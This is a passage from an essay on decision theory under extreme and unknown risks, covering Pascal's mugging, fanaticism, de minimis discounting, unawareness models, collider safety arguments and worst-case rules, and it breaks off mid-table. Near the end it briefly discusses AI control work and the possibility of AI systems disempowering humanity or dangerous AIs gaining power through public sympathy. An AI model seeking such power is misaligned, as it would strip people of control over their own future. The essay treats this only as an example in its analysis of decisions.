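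The proof that every theory must have one of these features starts with a guaranteed payoff of any size. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can outweigh a slight drop in its probability. A finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and each step is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

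### The same trades with losses

Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same argument works for bad outcomes. Imagine a woman with a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth of its length if she lets its probability rise by about 0.1 per cent of its present value. That seems like an excellent deal, and so does each one that follows. If she accepts 50,000 of them, she is certain to suffer for one year.

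If she turns down one of these deals, she refuses to make the suffering ten times shorter because doing so would make it very slightly more likely. If she accepts them all and approves of the result, she prefers a certain year of suffering to a danger that would almost certainly never have happened. If she thinks each deal is an improvement but the whole series is a mistake, her ranking is non-transitive.

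The threat-priority argument works only if she accepts them all. One point in its favour is that Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains, because an extra year of misery does not seem to matter less when it follows many others.

Still, a fanatic need not act on every threat. She holds that for each probability there is *some* loss large enough to outweigh a given sacrifice, but the loss she faces may be much smaller. If an oven has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would mean losing 200 loaves, a fanatical baker would start baking like anyone else.

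Fanaticism also applies to gains, and many goals have no upper limit. A baker who wants as many loaves as possible cannot do worse than zero, so she can lose a vast number of loaves only if she would otherwise have baked that many. She therefore has to weigh a tiny chance of losing a vast output against a tiny chance of creating one, and the threat has no automatic priority. For an agent that cares only about preventing suffering, the best possible outcome is no suffering, while there may be no limit to how bad things can get. Fanaticism supports putting threats first for this agent, but the threat-priority argument was supposed to hold for every goal.

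### Putting a ceiling on losses

An agent avoids fanaticism about losses if its utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how much any outcome can count. If the worst possible loss is a million units, a threat that the agent gives a one-in-a-billion chance can never justify giving up more than a thousandth of a unit, however much harm the mugger threatens.

The main drawback is that the agent becomes almost indifferent to further losses near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with gains, but their example is easy to reverse. Suppose that 10^10 years of misery is very close to the limit, and a coin toss will decide between that fate and an hour of happiness. The agent can add one second to the hour of happiness if it accepts 10^80 years of misery instead of 10^10. It takes the offer because the extra misery counts for almost nothing. Few people would call such an extreme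 willingness to gamble prudent.

A limit also makes choices depend on things the agent cannot affect. Francis, in *Summary*, gives a version with lives in a distant galaxy. A timid agent will sometimes prefer saving n people with probability p + q to saving a far larger number, N + n, with the slightly lower probability p. But suppose that, with probability p, someone else saves n people in the distant galaxy whichever option the agent picks. The agent is then choosing between saving N people with probability p and saving n people with the much smaller probability q. It ought to save the N people, since that option offers both the larger number and the better odds, but timidity makes it choose the other option.

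Timidity is also hard to defend when the payoff is unlikely to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. In a modified raffle, a win usually saves 10,000 people, but 1 per cent of wins fail and save only 999. Another change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved after a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who is timid about saving lives may have to prefer the original raffle, although every change looked like a clear improvement.

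Some philosophers put a limit on utility to escape paradoxes about infinity. Ord objects that this also changes how people should choose in finite cases. Someone who thinks that each additional happy life is equally good, however many others there are, would have to give up that belief. But the objection has less force against an agent whose goal is already limited. A space probe that has to send back 500 measurements can lose at most 500 measurements, so no mugger can threaten it with a larger loss.

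A person who accepts a limit may still be led to fanaticism if she is unsure whether the limit is correct. Suppose she has some credence in a theory without a limit, treats uncertainty about theories like uncertainty about facts, and prefers an option whenever one theory favours it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the theories she takes seriously. If one of these utilities is unlimited, so is the sum. Beckstead and Thomas treat this result as a puzzle rather than a proof that everyone should be reckless, because she could instead follow only the theory she finds most likely.

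### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way out is to treat probabilities below some threshold as if they were zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and risk regulators call it the de minimis principle. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal could tell the mugger that a chance of one in 10 quadrillion does not count.

The problem is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Consider 100,000 threats of which at most one can happen, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million. Each falls below the threshold, so an agent that checks them separately ignores them all, even though the probability that one of them happens is 5 per cent. The agent would reach the opposite verdict if it treated "one of these threats happens" as a single possibility, though the danger is the same.

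*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2020) turns this kind of problem into a dilemma. If people apply the threshold to risks one at a time, they may ignore a death that is certain to happen. For example, a lottery that will kill exactly one of two million people gives each of them a risk below one in a million. But ordinary agents cannot apply the threshold to all the risks together, because they have limited time and information. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) responds to critics who defend the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. The principle may well be useful as a shortcut, but that does not show that the risks it leaves out are unimportant.

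Beckstead and Thomas improve the principle by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. In the example with 100,000 threats, this removes at most the single worst threat and counts the rest. But the rule gives strange results near the threshold. If the chance of creating 10^80 lives falls just below the threshold, the rule treats it as no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. The rule also requires a ranked list of all the outcomes, which an agent worried about threats it has not imagined does not have.

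Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends ignoring some risks without using a probability threshold. His test is how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much it would call for a special explanation. A winning lottery ticket is improbable but not abnormal, whereas a mugger with magic powers would be very abnormal. A group of threats is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so how the agent divides them does not matter. A drawback is that an agent could ignore 100,000 abnormal threats even if their combined probability were 5 per cent. Stefánsson and Lundgren have also raised objections, to which Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

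An agent that ignores small probabilities can also lose money for nothing. Suppose a valley will face a 1.5 in a million risk of a flood that would kill everyone there if a coin lands heads, and no risk if it lands tails. A woman in the valley ignores risks below one in a million. She has a contract under which she pays £1 for complete protection if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the chance of a flood is only 0.75 in a million, so she ignores it. The contract then looks to her like an even chance of wasting £1, and she pays 10p to cancel it. If the coin lands tails, she has lost 10p for nothing. If it lands heads, the risk is too high for her to ignore, and she pays another 10p to restore the contract.

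Such a series of trades is a money pump, like the swaps of tea, coffee and cocoa that cost a drinker three pence. This one works on people who violate independence, the axiom that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both depend on the same coin toss. The philosopher Petra Kosonen considers this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. The woman could avoid the loss by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, but Gustafsson (2022) argues against this response in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

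Discounting also leaves many threats to consider. According to the *Summary* of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that discounting protects an agent from Pascal's mugging but does not undermine longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. She rejects the claim that the risks of human extinction are low enough to ignore.

### When dominance settles the choice

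In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), Christian Tarsney explores the consequences of a more permissive rule, which requires an agent only to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. A ticket with a 20 per cent chance of £10 dominates a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of £10. If the choice is between £1 for certain and a tiny chance of a fortune, neither option dominates the other, so the agent may choose either.

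This can guide an agent that cares about the total value in the world, even though it sounds weak, because such an agent is also very uncertain about everything else in the world. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty, many options with a higher expected value become dominant. The exceptions are options whose expected value is higher only because of a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff.

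In an invented example of a threat, an agent can give up 1 unit for certain to remove a chance p of a vast loss. The agent is also uncertain about the value of the rest of the world. Its probabilities for that value are symmetric around a centre and fall off exponentially on both sides, with an average distance from the centre of a million units. Giving up the unit is then the dominant choice only if p is at least about one in a million, even if the potential loss has no limit. If p is lower, the agent may either take the precaution or decline it.

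This approach rationally permits fanaticism but does not require it, which is enough to undermine the "must" in the threat-priority argument. The drawback is that the cut-off depends on the agent's uncertainty about distant matters that its choice does not affect. An agent that cares only about its own small project might also have too little background uncertainty for dominance to settle many of its choices.

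### Accepting fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the problems with rejecting the fanatical conclusion are good reasons to accept it. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and what they should do can depend on events in ancient India that nobody can now change. He adds that their choices can conflict with what they know they would prefer if they learned more. A woman might know that she would choose the same option whatever historians told her about ancient India, but choose a different one while she is uncertain.

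Beckstead and Thomas add that the intuition against recklessness may be unreliable, because nobody can properly imagine 10^50,000 years of life and anyone who met a real mugger would suspect a trick. If we stipulate that the probabilities are correct, a reckless choice may be less absurd than it sounds. Wilkinson's case for fanaticism is serious, and the fact that fanaticism seems ridiculous does not refute it.

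However, unlimited utilities also cause trouble. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize starts at 1 year of life and doubles with each head. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected years of life should prefer the gamble to any finite number of years. But every possible prize is finite, so if she holds one such gamble and can swap its result for a fresh gamble, she will want to swap whatever the result is, although the two gambles were equally good before she looked. If the prizes were years of suffering, she would accept any finite amount of suffering to avoid playing.

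Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on expected utility theory. Any reckless theory must give up one of two principles that are hard to deny. One is that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good no matter what happens. The other is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible result of that gamble. In *Infinite Prospects* (2021), Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs find that people with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information and reject expert advice. Economists usually criticise people who do not maximise expected utility for the same kinds of failure.

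Ord's hyperreal numbers solve part of the problem. They give the St Petersburg gamble a definite infinite value, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. But the gamble is still worth more than anything it can pay out. On Ord's scale, an eternity of happiness is infinitely better than the gamble, so any ordinary chance of it, however small, is worth more than the gamble. He accepts that this may mean giving up the continuity axiom, which rules out prizes so good that every chance of them outweighs any lesser good. Giving it up is not unreasonable, since Gustafsson claims compelling money-pump arguments for other axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

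Given some modest further assumptions, a reckless agent will also give up any finite payoff for a tiny chance of an infinite one. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a guaranteed year of life, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. In practice this might change people's actions less than one would expect, since a flourishing civilisation is probably the best means to both infinite and large finite payoffs, but it would change their reasons. Beckstead and Thomas note that the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover how to provide infinite value, while lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

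Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly everything to the search. Each failure makes them more confident that there is nothing to find, but never completely certain, so they never stop. People who feared an infinite loss would search for threats in the same way, unless they had a chance of an infinite gain to pursue instead. According to the threat-priority argument, rationality requires that endless search, but Beckstead and Thomas count it among the drawbacks of being reckless.

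## Can an agent put a probability on what it has not thought of?

Fanatics and their critics disagree about how much an unlikely outcome should count, but both views apply only to outcomes the agent has thought of. A doctor in 1970 had never thought of AIDS, and so had no credence in it to multiply by the stakes or to discount. If the threat-priority argument is about such dangers, its defender has to explain how an agent can reason about possibilities it has not thought of.

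### Why the usual models leave no room

Economists usually represent uncertainty with a state space, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An event is a set of these states, so "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains. An agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. One might hope to model the doctor by letting her reason badly about some of the states, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this fails. They assume three things about an agent who is unaware of an event:

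- She does not know that the event has happened, and she does not know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These conditions are hard to deny. A doctor may know that medicine has overlooked some disease, but she cannot know that it has overlooked AIDS without having thought of AIDS.

Most models also assume that an agent knows every trivial truth, meaning anything that holds in all states, such as "it will rain or it will not". Suppose, then, that the doctor is unaware of AIDS. She is also unaware of being unaware of it, so she does not know that she doesn't know about her unawareness. But nobody can ever know that she is unaware of AIDS, so "she does not know that she is unaware of AIDS" holds in every state. The model therefore treats it as a trivial truth, which she must know. This is a contradiction,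 and the only way out is for her to be aware of everything. In symbols, where U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, K stands for knowing, ¬ for "not", Ω for the set of all states and ∅ for the empty set:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Dropping the assumption about trivial truths does not help much. If the agent still knows whatever follows from each thing she knows, then being unaware of one event means she knows nothing.

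Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to these models' use of the same states as both the economist's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. The economist can include AIDS in a model of a doctor in 1970, but in the states the doctor herself considers, "the patient has AIDS" should be neither true nor false. Later models separate the two uses. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives a generalised state space in which several people can each be unaware of different things. Some philosophers also argue that standard models can still represent other notions of awareness. None of these models gives the doctor a way to include AIDS among the possibilities she considers.

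She also cannot check whether the list is complete. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke 2026) proves this for any agent whose knowledge is always true and who knows whatever follows from each thing she knows. If she learns of a new event, she discovers that her knowledge was incomplete before, but she cannot tell whether it is complete now. The result supports the opening step of the threat-priority argument but also limits it, because she cannot know that something is still missing. She may conclude only that there might be an unknown threat.

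### Adding "something else" to the list

If the baker's credences in a normal day, a failed oven and a late flour delivery add up to 1, she is certain that nothing else will happen. A simple fix is to add a catch-all, a single entry for "something I have not thought of", and give it some credence.

The catch-all has no description, however, so she cannot say how many loaves she would bake if "something else" happened. She also cannot say how likely "something else" would make a strange noise from the cellar, so Bayes' theorem doesn't tell her whether hearing one should raise her credence in it. Like the shipowner, she doesn't know what to buy either.

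Sometimes these gaps don't matter. Suppose the baker gives 1 per cent to a failed oven and 1 per cent to the catch-all, and knows that even on the strangest day she would bake between 0 and 300 loaves. As before, an inspection prevents a failure and costs her 10 loaves. If she starts baking, she expects

0.98 × 200 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × x = 196 + 0.01x

loaves, where x is her output if there is a surprise. If she inspects the oven first, she expects

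0.99 × 190 + 0.01 × y = 188.1 + 0.01y

where y is her output if there is a surprise after an inspection. Even if x is 0 and y is 300, baking straight away wins by 196 loaves to 191.1. She can make this choice without any idea of what the surprise would be, because her goal limits how much it could cost her.

### When the list grows

Once somebody names the missing possibility, the agent can give it a credence, but she must take that credence from the other possibilities. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the baker gives 2 per cent to a failed oven and 4 per cent to a late delivery, and then hears for the first time that a street market might close her road. If she gives this 10 per cent, the others shrink by a tenth, to 1.8 and 3.6 per cent, and a late delivery is still twice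 as likely as a failed oven. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because she could recover her old credences by supposing that the road stays open and applying Bayes' theorem to the new ones.

The rule does not determine whether she should give the market 1, 10 or 50 per cent. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that it is also sometimes wrong. Suppose the baker thinks her gas oven and her electric mixer are equally likely to break down this month. A neighbour then mentions power surges, which she had never heard of. Surges damage mixers but not gas ovens, so she should now think the mixer more likely to break down. A defender of the rule can reply that she has learned a fact about electricity as well as a new possibility, and that the rule covers only the new possibility. But people usually learn both at once.

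This makes it hard to plan for growing awareness. If a discovery could change the relative probabilities of the dangers the baker already knows, she cannot treat the catch-all as separate from the rest of her list.

### What a surprise is worth

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø went further and modelled an agent who expects that she may discover consequences she cannot now imagine. If her choices meet certain consistency conditions, she acts as if she assigned a probability to such a discovery and a utility to whatever she would find.

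Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply a similar idea to agents who may be wrong about what causes what. They use the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. He had not considered that people might breed cobras to collect it. Some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. An ordinary agent in their model is like the governor, in that it acts as though one of the causal theories it has thought of must be true. A more reflective agent knows that it may run into evidence that none of its theories can explain. It values an action a as follows:

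value(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × known value(a)

Here ξ(a) (the Greek letter xi) is the agent's credence that the action will lead to such a surprise. The number v* is its best guess at how good or bad it would be to have to abandon its present picture of the world. The known value is what it expects from the action if its present theories hold, including the benefit to later choices of anything it learns. The agent revises ξ as it sees what happens.

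In an invented case, an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A has a known value of 10 and a 2 per cent chance of a surprise. Action B, a precaution, has a known value of 8 and a 1 per cent chance of a surprise.

value(A) = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × v* = 9.8 + 0.02v*

value(B) = 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × v* = 7.92 + 0.01v*

B is better only if 0.01v* is less than −1.88, so v* must be below −188.

| Value of a surprise (v*) | Value of A | Value of B | Better action |
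|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | −0.2 | 2.92 | B |
| −188 | 6.04 | 6.04 | equal |
| 0 | 9.8 | 7.92 | A |
| 500 | 19.8 | 12.92 | A |

The agent should take the precaution only if it expects surprises to be almost 19 times as bad as A is good. Someone who believes an unknown loss could be of any size might accept that surprises are that bad, but she would then be relying on fanaticism as well as on her ignorance.

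If both actions have a 2 per cent chance of a surprise, A is worth 9.8 + 0.02v* and B is worth 7.84 + 0.02v*. A is better by 1.96 whatever v* is. Even an agent that greatly fears the unknown has no reason to choose B, because B carries the same risk. Unknown dangers affect a choice only if some options expose the agent to them more than others.

A precaution can also increase the agent's exposure to surprises. If B relies on an untested technology and has a 3 per cent chance of a surprise, its value is 7.76 + 0.03v*, and it is the better option only if v* is above 204. The agent would then be taking the precaution in the hope of a good surprise.

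Such hopes are sometimes reasonable. In 1928, mould accidentally ruined Alexander Fleming's bacteria, which led to the discovery of penicillin. Halpern and colleagues note that actions with poor known results but a good chance of revealing something new become attractive only when the agent has no better option. For example, a patient with no effective treatment may reasonably try an experimental drug that a healthy person should refuse.

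One weakness of the formula is that it uses the same v* for every action. A chemist who mixes two unlabelled liquids and a chemist who opens an unfamiliar textbook may be equally likely to be surprised, but their surprises will probably not be equally pleasant. If A and B have separate values for surprises, B can score higher than A even when the chance of a surprise is 2 per cent for both, as long as B's surprises are better by more than 98 units. To choose B on this basis, the agent needs evidence that B leads to better surprises, which a general fear of the unknown does not provide.

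The same paper gives an example of a precaution that prevents an agent from learning. An imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day because it believes that its god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. Every sunrise fits this belief. The members would discover their mistake if they skipped one prayer, but they believe that skipping one is too dangerous. An agent that always guards against a threat may never find out that the threat was not real.

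### Where the chance of a surprise could come from

Statisticians have a well-known method for estimating how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a warehouse manager has a log of 200 accidents, and 12 of them are the only accident of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is

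12 / 200 = 6 per cent.

The reason is that any of the 200 accidents could have been the latest. Whichever came last would have been new to the manager only if no other accident in the log was of the same kind, and this is true of 12 of the 200.

The estimate helps with ξ. If 40 of the 200 accidents at a second warehouse were of a kind that had happened only once, its manager should think the next accident more than three times as likely to be of a new kind as at the first warehouse. But the method assumes that future accidents will arise in the same way as past ones, and they won't if the firm installs robots. The estimate is also zero when every recorded kind of accident has happened at least twice, although the manager would be rash to rule out a new kind.

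More importantly for the threat-priority argument, the estimate does not measure how severe the next new kind of accident would be. That accident might be a jammed door or an explosion. A log also cannot include an accident that would have destroyed both the log and the people who keep it.

Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggested in 2013 that agents estimate v* from past surprises, an approach that Steele and Stefánsson also discuss favourably. A builder who finds that surprises added 15 per cent to the cost of her last 30 renovations can set aside 15 per cent for the next one, without guessing whether the cause will be rot or an old well under the kitchen. This is sensible when an agent has a record of similar cases. A government deciding whether to allow a new kind of technology may have no such record, and its answer may depend on which cases it uses for comparison.

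### Are the worst dangers still undiscovered?

Some people draw a more alarming lesson from the past. In 1900 nobody was worried about nuclear war, engineered viruses or hostile machine intelligence. Scientists linked the death of the dinosaurs to an asteroid only in 1980, and warned of nuclear winter only in 1983. If people discovered most of the gravest known dangers within a single lifetime, there are probably others they have not found, which may be worse.

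Toby Ord is unusual in putting a number on unforeseen dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates the chance that unforeseen human-made dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 30. This is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and far higher than the 1 in 1,000 he gives for nuclear war. He presents these numbers as rough judgements, and nobody could derive the figure for unforeseen dangers from data.

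The argument gives a reason to reserve some credence for unknown catastrophes. It is stronger for dangers that people create than for natural ones, since humans have survived natural hazards for some 300,000 years. But nuclear weapons were missing from lists in 1900 mainly because nobody had built any, so a statesman who put threats first at that time could not have taken specific measures against them. He could have supported general measures, such as better diplomacy or more research, but research also led to the bomb. The twentieth century also brought antibiotics and the eradication of smallpox, which were missing from the lists too. The record supports a high chance of surprises, but v* might be positive or negative.

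### When the argument for safety is wrong

A possibility nobody has thought of can also affect the probability of a familiar danger. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low, in part because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. He therefore could not have listed it among the possible errors.

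Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what such errors mean for reports that call a catastrophe very unlikely. A report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. A reader also needs to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

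where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Her credence in the catastrophe should be just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

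Their main case is the debate about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

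The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the case also shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

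The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that such a number means little if the estimate is much more likely than that to be wrong. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument has a flaw, and a flaw would mean a one in a billion chance of disaster, the risk is about 10^−13, which is 10^27 times as high as 10^−40.

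Whether a risk like that matters depends on the stakes. With 6.5 billion people alive, a probability of 10^−13 means less than a thousandth of an expected death, leaving aside future generations. Ord and colleagues get a more worrying result because they don't assume that disaster is so unlikely if the argument fails. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the risk is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 per cent. They write that people have very little idea what that chance should be, and that a lower figure would need a substantive argument.

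That is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and the whole dispute depends on it. Physicists can reduce their dependence on it by giving several independent arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. In the later safety study for the Geneva collider, they argued that tiny black holes should evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so matter could slow them down, and that if both claims were wrong, old stars should already have shown the damage.

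The formula gives agents a reason not to dismiss a threat just because an expert has called it nearly impossible. A risk that appears to fall below an agent's threshold for ignoring small probabilities may be above it once the agent allows for mistakes. But the formula applies to a named catastrophe, a machine that might cause it and could be switched off, and a safety argument that somebody can check. An agent has none of these for a danger nobody has imagined.

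### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. The expected losses balance, so the agent can ignore them, as with the bunker that might as easily cause an unknown disaster as prevent one.

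This seems right about pencils, but it is less clear that the unknown effects of a large project balance. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space and time, cannot assume such a balance. The effects they have not thought of may be larger than all those they have thought of, and may decide whether an action does more good than harm.

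One of his examples is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. A campaigner may discover a new worry, for instance that public sympathy for AI systems could help dangerous ones take power. She then has to ask whether the considerations she still hasn't discovered are also likely to count against the campaign. To answer with Bayes' theorem, she would need to know how likely she was to discover this worry under each possible set of undiscovered considerations, and she has little basis for estimating those probabilities.

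Her list may also be a biased sample. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons why acting helps, and cautious people of ways it could go wrong. Her friends and reading habits also affect which ideas she encounters. She has some reasons to think her list is too favourable to the campaign and others to think it is too unfavourable, but these need not balance.

DiGiovanni therefore evaluates each action under many different assignments of probability, and calls one action better than another only if it does better under all of them. He applies this to AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. In his illustration, AI control work could lower the chance that AIs disempower humanity and then settle space by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. One possible harm is that the work makes AI companies complacent. Some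 assignments favour the work and others count against it, so he reaches no verdict.

Having no verdict is different from having a tie. A slightly higher salary would settle the choice between two equally good jobs, but an extra £10 a year probably won't settle it for a woman who cannot compare a career in law with a career in music. On DiGiovanni's view, impartial altruists often face options they cannot compare, where a little extra evidence for one option is not enough to make it the better choice.

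The example's weak point is the width of its ranges. DiGiovanni admits that he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. But a range that includes both good and bad results almost automatically yields no verdict, so somebody who thinks AI control is clearly more likely to help than to harm will reject the example. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who hold that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for such work. He thinks they underestimate how often well-meant projects backfire. Settling the disagreement would take evidence about how particular projects fail, which neither side can get from the fact that people overlook things alone.

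A natural practical reply, described in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, is that if DiGiovanni is right, nobody has a good reason to choose any action over another, so people may as well assume that he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, which could guide them when impartial calculation cannot. The reply also doesn't show that he is wrong, because a view with inconvenient consequences can still be true.

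His argument is about people who care about everything that will ever happen. He grants that more local goals are much less sensitive to unknown effects, and the baker could choose without knowing what her surprise would be. A defender of the threat-priority argument might welcome his objection to cancellation, because it means an agent with a vast goal cannot simply dismiss unknown threats. But an agent that cannot tell whether a precaution would make things better or worse has no obligation to take it.

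## What do worst-case rules recommend when probabilities are missing?

An agent that has no idea how likely a threat is might decide to prepare for the worst. Economists and statisticians have developed exact rules for doing this that don't need one definite probability for each possibility. These rules sometimes put protection first, as a defender of the threat-priority argument might hope, but usually because the agent knows enough about the threat to see how protection would help.

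### Ellsberg's urn

Much of the interest in these rules comes from the bets that Ellsberg (1961) described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. His example with two urns already conflicts with expected utility, but the conflict is easier to see in a version with a single urn, which EconPort, a website for teaching economics, also presents. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if the ball has a winning colour.

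| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Again they avoid the unknown mix, and no single set of credences fits both choices. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in the three colours. If she prefers red to black, then r > b. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, so b > r.

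Ellsberg held that nobody could infer even rough probabilities from such choices, but that the people who make them choose deliberately and follow a simple rule. Such people may be less common than Ellsberg's fame suggests. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports an experiment with similar bets in which ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. The subjects mostly came closer to treating the unknown colours as equally likely.

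### Four rules for an orchard

Suppose a fruit grower can spend this year's money either on more trees or on nets that protect against hail. Her harvest, in tonnes, would be:

| | No hail | Hail |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 100 | 20 |
| Nets | 40 | 30 |

Maximin considers only the worst outcome of each option. If u(a, s) is the utility of option a when the world is in state s, she should choose the option with the highest value of

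min over s of u(a, s).

That is 20 tonnes for trees and 30 for nets, so she should buy nets.

But the grower may know something about how often it hails. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) describe an agent with a whole set C of probability assignments. She works out each option's expected utility under every assignment P in the set, and chooses the option with the highest value of

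min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where Σ means adding up over the states. If the grower thinks the chance of hail is between 5 and 30 per cent, 30 per cent is the worst case for both options. Trees are then worth 76 tonnes and nets 37, so she should buy trees.

This rule also leads to the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. There may be no black balls, so a bet on black is worth $0 at worst, while a bet on red is worth about $33. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth about $33 at worst, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth about $67.

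Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent chooses in this way if her preferences satisfy certain conditions. One is uncertainty aversion, which means she never objects to hedging between options she finds equally good. Tossing a coin to decide between a bet on black and a bet on yellow is a hedge, since it gives exactly one chance in three of winning, whatever the urn contains. Another is a weaker form of the independence axiom that covers only mixtures with a guaranteed outcome. A rational agent may satisfy these conditions, but the proof does not show that she must.

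Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and the worst outcome:

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. The grower should buy nets only if her α is below 1/7.

Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best that the agent could have achieved in the same state. She should choose the option with the lowest value of

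max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

where b runs over all the options. If the grower buys trees and it hails, she gets 10 tonnes less than nets would have given her. If she buys nets and it does not hail, she gets 60 tonnes less than she could have had. She should therefore buy trees.

| Rule | Trees | Nets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
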